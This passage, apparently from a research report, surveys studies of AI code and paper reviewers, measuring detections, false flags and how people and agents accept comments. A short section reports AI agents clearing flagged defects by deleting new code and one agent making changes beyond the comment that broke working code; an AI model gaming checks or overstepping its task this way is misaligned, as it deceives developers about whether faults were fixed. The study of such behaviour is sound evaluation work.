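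One likely reason is that the harder tests leave out the easy faults. The wrong Django patches had already passed one set of tests, and everyone who looked at the original pull request had missed the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*. Many of the bugs in the short programs were deliberate changes to correct code, which Mahmud's comparison suggests are easier to catch.

The short programs also come with a written description of what they should do. A pull request's description may contain little about how the rest of the program depends on the changed code. Apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose workings aren't public, the reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* saw only the pull request's description and the diff, and couldn't open other files or run anything.

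The scoring differs too. A reviewer can get credit for rejecting a buggy function without saying what is wrong with it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the reviewer has to identify the one recorded bug, and a comment about a different real bug doesn't count as a detection.

A reviewer also needs stronger evidence before objecting when changes are longer. Suppose it judges each function in a 20-function change separately and wrongly objects to 16% of sound functions, the rate for the longest prompt on Farrag's audited labels. If its mistakes are independent, it will object to something in 97% of fault-free changes. To reduce that share to 10%, it can object to only about 0.5% of sound functions. With a d′ of 3.4 and equal spread, it would then catch 80% of buggy functions instead of 99%. That is still far above the one-third that the best systems found in *CR-Bench-v2*, so harder faults and missing context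 probably explain most of the gap between 99% and one-third.

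## How well do AI reviewers find errors in scientific papers?

In scientific peer review, the nearest equivalent to accepting a flag is revising a manuscript, or a review of it, after reading an AI system's comments. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, measured how often peer reviewers revised their reviews after reading such comments in a randomised trial for its 2025 meeting.

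*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews. Soon after a reviewer posted one of these, an AI system read it and commented on vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments. They later changed 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group.

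The control group shows how many reviews would have changed without AI comments, which most studies of code review can't show. The AI system made no comments on 3,521 of the selected reviews, mostly because it found nothing to improve, so the comparison slightly overstates the system's effect. But even if none of those reviews changed, 22.4% of all selected reviews did, so the comments raised the share of reviews that changed by at least 13 percentage points.

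The trial doesn't show that the comments were correct. They were about the reviews, not errors in the papers, and a request to make a criticism more specific is rarely true or false. The system could have been clearly wrong when it told a reviewer that the paper already answered a question, but it seldom made such comments because it had to be certain and quote the relevant passage.

Reviewers adopted about 18% of the 69,836 comments, according to a language model that compared the versions of each review. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. However, all 100 pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received, so the comparison didn't test the comments that reviewers ignored. Reviewers who posted well before the deadline were more likely to revise, so adoption also depended on reviewers'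 habits.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a similar experiment with authors, covering more than 31,000 manuscripts. This experiment also tracks revisions, so it measures the influence of AI comments rather than their accuracy.

### Planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. Some errors were false statements, and others were gaps where Litvak had deleted information readers need, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The table shows seven of the systems.

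| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The systems that caught more errors generally posted more comments, so they may have caught more partly because they flag problems more readily. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest errors, but 24% of its comments matched a planted error, the highest share of any system. The share for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning was 14%.

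Neither share measures precision, because the original papers already had faults and nobody checked the comments that didn't match a planted error. GPT-5.5's precision could be anywhere from about 14%, if all its unmatched comments were wrong, to 100%, if they were all right. Litvak's design therefore measures sensitivity to the planted errors but gives almost no information about how often reviewers flag errors that aren't there.

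The sensitivities also depend on how hard Litvak made the test. The systems caught nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak replaced them with subtler ones. GPT-5.5's score of 71% is useful for comparing it with other systems on these papers, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 finds 71% of the errors in a typical psychology paper.

Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors and missed seven, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be missing. Overlap between the systems' findings would not have revealed these seven errors. Pooling also leaves many comments to read, since the 11 systems posted 3,641 on the 10 papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates. Running the same model three times uncovered no additional errors, so the gains came from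 combining different models.

Alharbi (2026) found much weaker results in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 contradictions and invalid claims in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The models detected 12.1% of them with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check numbers and figures.

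Without a count of false flags, it isn't clear whether that instruction made the models check more carefully or only made them more likely to object. Alharbi also had the models review unaltered papers, but used those reviews only to study the scores. Half of the reviews that the models wrote without access to the figures still described figures, which is some evidence that the models made things up.

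### Expert ratings of real comments

An evaluator can avoid artificial errors by asking experts to judge reviewers' comments on real papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and three AI reviewers, which could read the supplementary files and code and make up to five criticisms per paper.

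The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then rated the importance of the correct ones from 0 to 2. If a criticism was at least marginally important, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, were rated 2 for importance and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewers overall for each paper.

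| Reviewer | Correct | Mean importance (0–2) | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. This may be partly because the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit and many also listed small points.

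The ratings are somewhat uncertain. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its importance 60% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, the scientists would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance. Agreement appears much stronger by Gwet's AC1, the statistic Kim and colleagues prefer. Either way, random mistakes by the raters would tend to hide differences between reviewers rather than create them.

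The scientists also left 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The most common complaint, in 54 of them, was that the AI didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. In another 46 comments, the scientists complained that the AI's demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

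In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that the AI had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a study of air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation and several lines of text on correcting it. That claim is a false flag by any standard, but the particle-physics comment is harder to classify because it was accurate, yet the authors had no reason to act on it.

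Correctness in this study is close to precision. The study can't measure sensitivity, because nobody searched the papers for errors that all the reviewers had missed. Kim and colleagues measure how many of the human reviewers' criticisms the AI reviewers also made, but that is a poor substitute for sensitivity, since human reviewers rarely make the same points. About 26% of one human's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper, and a single AI reviewer matched about 27%.

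A later test by Kim and colleagues shows that precision can reveal little about coverage. They ran GPT-5.4 with a limit of 5 criticisms per paper and then 15, and had an AI judge apply the scientists' three standards. With the higher limit, the share of GPT-5.4's criticisms that met all three standards barely changed, from 94% to 95%, but its coverage of the human reviewers' best criticisms rose from 27% to 42%.

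### Human reviews as the answer key

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) treats human reviews as the ground truth and reports both recall and false alarms. Wu wanted a more objective measure than authors' opinions, which can be very favourable. In pilots at two computer-science conferences, 92.1% of participants found AI feedback helpful. The study used 20 past submissions to computer-architecture conferences, for which Wu had the original reviews. Ten AI reviewers with different personas, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, commented on each paper.

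The AI reviewers covered 85% of the human reviewers' concerns on average. They covered 139 of the 145 concerns that were classed as major when Wu converted the reviews. They made 94 comments per paper, of which 29 matched no human concern. Wu counts these as false alarms but acknowledges that many may be valid. Kim and colleagues found that 82% of the AI criticisms that no human had made were correct. If the same share of Wu's 29 were correct, about 5 would be false.

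The 85% is probably an overestimate too. A comment counted as a match if it took "a related angle" on a human concern, and with 94 comments on a paper, some will be related to almost anything a human says. In the *Nature* study, three AI reviewers who together made at most 15 criticisms covered 46% of those made by humans.

Coverage and the number of unmatched comments were both higher with ten AI reviewers than with four. With four, coverage was 72% and there were 9 unmatched comments per paper. A lower threshold for reporting faults would also raise both figures, so the larger panel wasn't necessarily better at telling faults from sound work.

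Neither coverage nor the false-alarm rate differed significantly between accepted and rejected papers. The study covered 20 papers from 12 projects, so it could have detected only a large difference. There is also little reason to expect one, because both measures compare one set of comments with another and don't depend directly on the paper's quality. For example, an AI panel could match every complaint about a paper whether the paper is weak or strong.

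The AI reviewers tended to give accepted papers higher overall recommendations. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average recommendation, weighted by how well each AI reviewer's expertise fitted the paper, was −0.23 for accepted papers and −0.43 for rejected ones. The reviewers were harsh, with a negative average on 19 of the 20 papers. The difference is evidence that they can distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, but that isn't the same as finding errors, since conferences also reject sound papers for being unoriginal or unimportant.

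### Altered and clean copies

Of these studies, only Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both detection of known errors and false flags on unaltered papers. They made three altered copies each of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The altered copies contained 357 planted errors in total, usually four per copy, one from each category in the table below. Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered copies and a clean copy of each paper, although one system reviewed only the astrophysics papers.

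The table shows the two systems with the highest overall detection rates. One is Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built. It combines several models and checks equations with algebra software, numbers with code, and citations by reading the cited papers. The other system is GPT-5.5 alone, with a long prompt based on Skepthical's instructions.

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
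|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 18.2% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| General | 82.2% | 72.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| **All** | 70.6% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find, especially in astrophysics, where catching one often required reading the cited paper. Claude Code could have downloaded those papers but never did, and it caught 26.7% of the astrophysics citation errors with the long prompt. The general category includes both typos and abstracts that contradict the rest of the paper, and each counts as one error.

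Other systems did much worse. With a one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 12% of the errors in astrophysics and 11% in machine learning. Two small models trained on peer-review data found less than 3% in either field.

Zubeldia and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 10% for most systems. They define this rate as the share of a system's flags on clean copies that are clearly false, so it is closer to one minus precision than to the share of sound papers that a system flags. The clean copies can also contain the authors' own mistakes. Skepthical made about seven flags per clean astrophysics paper, and the judges classed only 2.8% of these flags as clearly false.

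The difference in definition changes how the results look. These are the figures for the machine-learning papers:

| System | Planted errors found | Flags on 15 clean papers | Clearly false flags | False share of flags | False flags per clean paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 63.9% | 131 | 12 | 9.2% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81.1% | 69 | 9 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
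| Skepthical | 76.7% | 99 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.27 |

With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 finds more errors and makes slightly fewer false flags per paper. The published rate, the share of its flags that are false, still worsens from 9.2% to 13.0%, but only because the prompt removes many harmless flags from the total. In free-response terms, a change of criterion alone can't explain finding more errors with fewer false flags. The long prompt therefore seems to have improved GPT-5.5's discrimination, though a difference of three false flags could easily be chance.

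A shorter version of the prompt only told the models what kinds of error to look for. On the astrophysics papers, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate from 36.7% to 52.5%, but the share of its flags that were false rose from 1.0% to 19.3%. With the long prompt, Claude's detection rate was almost the same, at 53.3%, and 5.2% of its flags were false. Claude therefore made fewer false flags with the long prompt than with the short one, unless the long prompt led it to make nearly four times as many flags overall.

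False flags were most common in mathematics. Across the more capable systems, 30% of the mathematics flags on clean astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those on clean machine-learning papers. Of the general flags, 3% were false. The machine-learning papers had fewer equations, and perhaps fewer genuine mistakes in them, which alone would raise the share of flags that were false. The gap between the two fields therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the systems were worse at mathematics in machine learning.

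The weakest part of the audit is how false flags were judged. Skepthical's mathematics module judged which mathematics flags were false, including Skepthical's own, so the comparison may favour Skepthical. Three language models judged the general flags, but their verdicts correlated only weakly to moderately with one another (0.32 to 0.58), and nobody checked them against a human's. The detection results are better supported. One of the researchers judged 132 detection decisions for one paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the models on 127. In the other five cases, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

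The audit doesn't report an ordinary false-positive rate, so readers can't calculate d′ from it. But the clean copy contains the original version of every altered passage, so an evaluator could count how often a reviewer alleges the same error in each version. A reviewer that objected to 80% of the altered passages and 2% of the originals would have a d′ of 2.9, and the evaluator wouldn't have to decide how many error-free passages a paper contains. That d′ would apply only to planted errors, and some of the originals might also be wrong.

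## How can people's acceptance habits be measured separately?

An evaluator can also calculate d′ and c for the people who receive a reviewer's comments. An author who reads a flag has to decide whether it points to a real fault, which is a detection task like the reviewer's. Accepting a true flag is a hit and accepting a false one is a false alarm, so the acceptance habits $a_1$ and $a_0$, which link the acceptance rate to precision, are the author's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

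| | $a_1$ | $a_0$ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A's team** | 75% | 15% | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| **Agreeable team** | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |

The agreeable team is slightly worse at telling true flags from false ones, but it differs mainly in accepting flags on much weaker evidence. If reviewer A's team became lenient enough to also accept 60% of false flags, it would accept about 98% of true ones.

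Teams with the same acceptance rate can also differ in how well they tell true flags from false ones. A team that accepts 60% of true flags and 45% of false ones would accept 55% of reviewer A's flags, the same share as reviewer A's own team, but its d′ would be only 0.38. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) opens with a similar case, in which two forensic analysts get identical results with different AI tools but use different decision strategies.

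In 1985, Robert Sorkin and David Woods analysed an automatic alarm and the person monitoring it as two detectors in series. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) likewise gives the human and the machine each their own d′ and criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which draws on work by Langer and colleagues from 2024, describes the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task and distinguishes two reasons people do it badly: the relevant information may be hidden or scattered, or people may lack the attention, motivation or training to notice it. For example, more time would help an author who misjudges a flag because they are rushing late on a Friday, but not one who misjudges it because the relevant code is in another team's repository.

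### Acting on a flag and trusting silence

The author also has to decide what to do when the reviewer posts nothing. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person working with a detector should use a lenient criterion after an alert and a strict one when there is no alert.

The rule for choosing a reviewer's operating point also works for people, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to those who check AI-assisted work. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, how much evidence they should require before objecting depends only on the odds that the change is sound. Those odds are 80 to 160, or 0.5, after reviewer A flags a change, and 720 to 40, or 18, after it passes one.

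If the members of reviewer A's team have a d′ of 1.71 for passed changes too, and their evidence is independent of the reviewer's, they should accept about 90% of true flags and 33% of false ones. They should also object to about 20% of the faulty changes that reviewer A passed and 0.5% of the sound ones. Their actual habits are stricter, as if an unnecessary edit were nearly three times as bad as a missed fault.

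A team could judge every flag well and still never read the code the reviewer left unflagged. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found signs of this in an experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an automated review mostly looked at the code it flagged instead of searching the rest. They found more low-severity issues than developers working without one, but no more high-severity issues.

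To measure how much people trust an AI reviewer's silence, an evaluator can give them changes with known faults that the reviewer missed. Half of the participants see a review with no comments and half see no review. The difference in how many faults the two groups find is the effect of the silence.

### What hospitals learned from ignored alerts

Hospitals had a similar problem with prescribing software long before AI reviewers existed. The software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors often override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. When experts checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records, the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A high override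 rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the alerts were useless.

In one of those studies, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. The experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Doctors had therefore wrongly dismissed about 6% of the allergy alerts and 69% of the kidney alerts, although the override rates were almost identical.

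An override can be appropriate even when the alert is correct. A doctor may knowingly prescribe two drugs that interact and monitor the patient, much as a developer may leave a real fault in a prototype.

Habits also differ from doctor to doctor. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, compared the 25 most frequent overriders of kidney alerts with other prescribers who had received more than 20 such alerts. The frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the others 78.9%, but similar shares of those overrides were appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%). Of the 16 extra alerts per hundred that the frequent overriders dismissed, only about 2 were dismissed appropriately. The frequent overriders seem to have been less willing to accept any alert, rather than better at spotting bad ones, though the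 comparison is based on only 289 overrides.

Park, Chae and colleagues give enough detail in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) to measure both habits. They examined 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department and judged 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher across all types.

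According to the software's log, doctors overrode 200 of these alerts and accepted 182. The accepted alerts were hardly more likely to be relevant than the overridden ones (7.7% against 7.0%). But patients' records showed that after at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances, a doctor prescribed the same drug to the same patient again within 48 hours. The table shows how much this affects the doctors' apparent ability to tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones.

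| Rule for acceptance | Relevant alerts accepted | Irrelevant alerts accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log shows the order changed | 14 of 28 (50%) | 168 of 354 (47%) | 0.1 |
| Order changed and not reissued | 13 of 28 (46%) | 8 of 354 (2%) | 1.9 |

By the first rule, the doctors could barely tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. By the second, they were about as good at it as reviewer A's team is with flags, but with a much higher criterion. (Park and colleagues couldn't judge the response to six of the irrelevant alerts. Counting all six as accepted would lower the second d′ to 1.7.)

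Even in the second row, the doctor's response may have influenced whether Park and colleagues judged an alert relevant, because they defined a relevant alert as one that suited the patient and also helped the doctor prescribe. They also drew nearly half of the sample from apparent acceptances, so the two percentages don't apply to the department's alerts in general.

Researchers in this field have come to treat the override rate as an inadequate measure of alert quality. Park and colleagues used an existing framework to judge the alert and the doctor's response separately, and Cho and colleagues wrote that the optimal override rate is uncertain. Whether overrides are justified also affects what a hospital should do about an alert. Poly and colleagues suggest revising the alerts that doctors mostly override for good reason, such as those for allergies and duplicate drugs. Doctors ignore the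 kidney alerts just as often, but removing them for that reason could harm patients.

### What moves acceptance besides truth

Cynthia and colleagues looked for features of AI review comments that predict acceptance. They counted a comment as accepted if a human resolved the conversation or said that the issue was fixed. People accepted 75.5% of comments with a suggested edit and 64.6% of comments without one. After adjustment for the other features, the odds of acceptance were 1.62 times as high for comments with a suggested edit. Longer comments were accepted slightly less often, mainly when they concerned functional defects. The median length of comments about those defects was 480 characters for accepted comments and 634 for unaccepted ones. Clarity and relevance, as scored by a language model, made little difference.

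A suggested edit could help authors see whether a comment is right, or it could just save them typing. Suppose it multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.62 for true and false flags alike. Reviewer A's team would then accept 83% of true flags and 22% of false ones, and the overall acceptance rate would rise from 55% to 63% with no change in the reviewer's accuracy. An evaluator who still used the team's old acceptance rates for true and false flags would estimate the reviewer's precision at 79% instead of 67%.

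The evidence on experience is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues found that newcomers acted on a far larger share of valid comments than the most experienced contributors did. Cynthia and colleagues classed the most active fifth of developers in each project as core developers. Of the Copilot comments resolved by the pull request's author, core developers resolved 78.1%. But core developers may receive most of the comments, so this doesn't show that they accept a larger share.

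All these features together predict acceptance not much better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.58 in Cynthia and colleagues' model. The model had no information about whether the comments were true. Truth, the project and the person may each explain some of the variation in acceptance that the model didn't predict.

To find out how a feature affects $a_1$ and $a_0$ separately, researchers need comments or edits whose correctness they already know. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to accept or reject a code revision written in response to a review comment, and controlled whether the revision was correct. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no detectable effect.

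Complexity therefore raises the equivalent of $a_0$. If it also raises $a_1$, people may just be more willing to accept revisions they are unsure about. If $a_1$ stays the same or falls, they have become worse at judging revisions.

Surveys of people's habits can't replace such experiments. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of 1,202 respondents said they had checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid or relevant, but their answers don't show how well they checked. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they require more evidence to approve AI-written changes than to approve human-written ones.

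Behaviour on GitHub suggests the opposite. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer inline comments. Over the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, and the size of the agents' pull requests didn't change. The agents' code may have improved in other ways, but the study links the rise to reviewers' experience and not to the calendar date. The study measured approval of pull requests, not acceptance of review comments, but if acceptance habits drift in the same way, an estimate of $a_1$ and $a_0$ from January could be wrong by December.

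### Training a filter on acceptance

A post by the software company Atlassian describes how it filters AI review comments by predicted acceptance. One language model drafts the comments, and a smaller model, the comment ranker, scores each draft from 0 to 1 for how likely the code's author is to change the commented line afterwards. Atlassian trained the ranker on more than 53,000 comments to its own developers, and posts only drafts that score above a threshold chosen through A/B tests. The ranker helped raise the share of comments followed by such a change to 40–45%, close to the company's figure of about 45% for human comments.

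The ranker's input is the comment without the code, so it can't check whether the comment is true of that change. It can improve precision by learning which kinds of comment are usually wrong, but it can also learn which kinds authors act on whether or not the comments are right.

Suppose that comments about race conditions, which are faults that depend on timing, are right 60% of the time. Authors find them hard to follow, so they accept 50% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Comments about missing input checks are right only 40% of the time, but the fix takes one line, so authors accept 90% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. The acceptance rates are then 34% for race conditions and 66% for input checks. A ranker that predicted these rates perfectly and removed comments below 50% would remove the comments about race conditions, even though they are right more often.

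When Atlassian switched the drafting model from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5, the acceptance rate hardly changed. Atlassian takes this as a sign that the ranker selects good comments whichever model writes them, but a ranker that selects for acceptance could keep the rate steady even if the accuracy of the comments changed. The rate dropped from about 40% to 33% when Atlassian extended the reviewer from a few repositories to all of them, and recovered after retraining on comments from the wider group. The new teams' code or habits could explain the drop without any change in the reviewer.

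Retraining can also lock in the kinds of comment the ranker removes, because authors can't act on comments they never see. Unless Atlassian posts some low-scoring comments at random, later versions of the ranker will have no data on the kinds of comment that earlier versions removed.

### When an AI agent receives the comments

Some code authors hand review comments to an AI agent. In 23 of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer had asked an agent to deal with the comment. In interviews with Newman and colleagues, some developers complained that code authors had become go-betweens for their agents.

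An agent told to fix whatever the reviewer reports may accept nearly everything. If it accepts 98% of true flags and 95% of false ones, its d′ is only 0.4. Its acceptance rate would be 97% if two-thirds of the flags were true and 96% if one-third were, so the rate would barely depend on the reviewer's accuracy.

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a pipeline in which one agent writes code, a second reviews it and a third applies the comments. Imbue ran the review on 15 pieces of code that already passed all their tests. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, mostly missing tests. In one case, the third agent made changes beyond what the comment asked for and broke working code. Accepting a correct comment can therefore still make code worse, and since most of the comments were reasonable, accepting false ones wasn't the main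 risk here.

The agents also changed more lines when they received full comments instead of summaries. Claude Sonnet averaged 46 lines with full comments and 19 with summaries, while the stronger Claude Opus averaged 11 and 9. Telling the agent to address an issue only when confident eliminated Sonnet's worst failures, so one sentence in an agent's instructions can change a team's acceptance habits.

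Agents can also clear a flag without fixing the fault. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted defects in 25 pull requests and had three Claude models respond to findings from a commercial checker that Wynter's company makes. By default, the checker also warns an agent that has deleted a file. With that warning turned off, the small, medium and large models cleared the defects by removing newly added code in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs, respectively. A rule that counts any change to the flagged code as an acceptance would include all of these runs.

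Wynter also asked the agents to review five changes without planted defects, this time with no findings from the checker. They usually edited the code anyway, which suggests that an agent told to look for problems needs little evidence to act.

The reviewer's writing style may affect agents as well as people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) models a language model that accepts or rejects recommendations as a detector with its own d′ and c. According to the paper, a more elaborate account of the reasoning could make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′, or give the model more claims to doubt, which would shift c toward rejection. Either effect could change the acceptance rate even if the recommendations were equally accurate.

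Agents are easy to test because an evaluator can give an agent thousands of flags that experts have already judged, count how many true and false ones it accepts, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. Evaluators should calculate separate acceptance rates for agents and people.

### Estimating $a_1$ and $a_0$ for people

One method starts from comments that people have already accepted or ignored. The evaluator draws a random sample of each, mixes them, and has experts judge whether each flag is true. Let $A$ be the acceptance rate, $t_a$ the share of accepted flags that are true, and $t_i$ the share of ignored flags that are true. Then

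$$a_1 = \frac{A\,t_a}{A\,t_a + (1-A)\,t_i} \qquad a_0 = \frac{A(1-t_a)}{A(1-t_a) + (1-A)(1-t_i)}$$

Suppose reviewer A's team has accepted 55% of its flags over several months. Experts judge 100 accepted flags and 100 ignored ones, and find that 91 of the accepted flags and 37 of the ignored ones are true. The formulas give 75% for $a_1$ and 15% for $a_0$, with margins of error of about 5 and 8 points from sampling alone. Without weighting by the acceptance rate, the raw counts would give 71% and 13%.

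The experts should see the code as it was when the reviewer commented, without the author's reply, later commits or any sign of whether the author accepted the flag. Otherwise they may judge a flag true because the author accepted it, which would make the team look better at telling true flags from false ones than it is. Random mistakes by the experts make the team look worse at this than it is, because they make the accepted and ignored flags look more alike.

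The same sample also gives the reviewer's precision directly, at 67%. An evaluator who could repeat the exercise every month wouldn't need $a_1$ and $a_0$ to estimate precision. Knowing them is useful between samples, when only the acceptance rate is available, and for telling whether a change in that rate came from the reviewer or the team.

The other method is to show developers comments already known to be true or false, with their consent, on copies of real code. Planting false comments in live reviews would deceive colleagues and could introduce new faults into the product. The true comments should describe faults that experts have confirmed. The false ones should be mistakes that an AI reviewer actually made, since invented mistakes may be easier to reject. The proportion of false comments should match what developers normally see, because people who expect more false comments may become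 stricter about which ones they accept.

With 20 true and 20 false flags per person, the margin of error for one developer's $a_1$ is nearly 20 points. Pooling the results of ten developers would reduce it to about 6 points, or somewhat more if their habits differ widely. Separate estimates for different kinds of comment, such as those with and without a suggested edit, need correspondingly more flags.

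Developers who know they are being tested may check comments more carefully than they do on a busy day. An evaluator can check for this by predicting the team's acceptance rate from the habits measured in the test and the precision measured in the blind sample. If the prediction is 55% but the team accepts 70% of flags in its daily work, the test habits don't match the daily ones, and the evaluator should use the habits measured in the blind sample instead.

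## How should a study that compares AI reviewers be designed?

A company choosing between two AI code reviewers, X and Y, should describe the study it would run with unlimited time and money before it plans one it can afford. This step comes from *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), a tool for judging bias in studies of diagnostic tests. Its users define an "ideal test accuracy trial" for their question and then assess each accuracy estimate in four domains. Rating estimates rather than whole studies makes sense because one study can measure the false-positive rate well and sensitivity badly.

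| QUADAS-3 domain | Question in code review | Choice for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Which changes? | Every change that authors open after a set date, until the sample is full |
| Index test (the test under study) | Which reviewer version, settings and threshold? | Both reviewers on every change, with settings frozen beforehand |
| Target condition | What is a fault, and who decides? | A functional defect worth fixing before release, according to experts who don't know which reviewer reported it |
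| Analysis | Which results count, and how? | All changes, including failed runs, with X and Y compared change by change |

In *QUADAS-C*, Yang, Mallett and colleagues add questions about comparisons between tests to the previous version of the tool. The new questions include whether every participant took both tests and whether the study gave one test an advantage. The tool is meant for people reviewing published studies, but they suggest that investigators also consult it when planning a study.

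### Choosing the changes

Using consecutive changes, or a random sample of them, prevents the results from depending on which changes someone finds interesting. The way participants are selected is a common weakness in medical studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* used QUADAS-3 to assess the risk of bias in 28 accuracy estimates for a stain that detects a cancer mutation. It rated 20 of them at high risk because of how participants were chosen, more than in any other domain.

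A study can overstate a reviewer's accuracy if it collects changes with known faults separately from clean ones. Pavlou and colleagues warn that in medicine this design tends to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the healthiest of the healthy. They cite a review of 184 studies in which such designs inflated test performance threefold, measured as a ratio of odds. With that much inflation, a reviewer with a true sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% might appear to have 72% and 6%.

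Enrichment can be sound if the faulty and clean items come from one well-defined group of known size. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* drew such samples from a group of patients with suspected blood clots and got accuracy estimates close to those from the whole group. The design saves money when the test is expensive and the diagnoses are already known. In code review, running the AI is usually cheap, and finding out which changes are faulty is the expensive part. Shen and colleagues paid $23.30 for 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, or about 9 cents each, while an expert may need half an hour to check one change. The company should therefore run both reviewers on every change and limit the expert checks.

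A model may also have seen the fault and its fix in training if the code is public. Private changes newer than both models are safer. A reviewer can also find the answer during the test. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues blocked all internet access except to the model itself. Yang and colleagues, in their study of instruction files for AI agents, turned off web tools and trimmed the repositories' version history.

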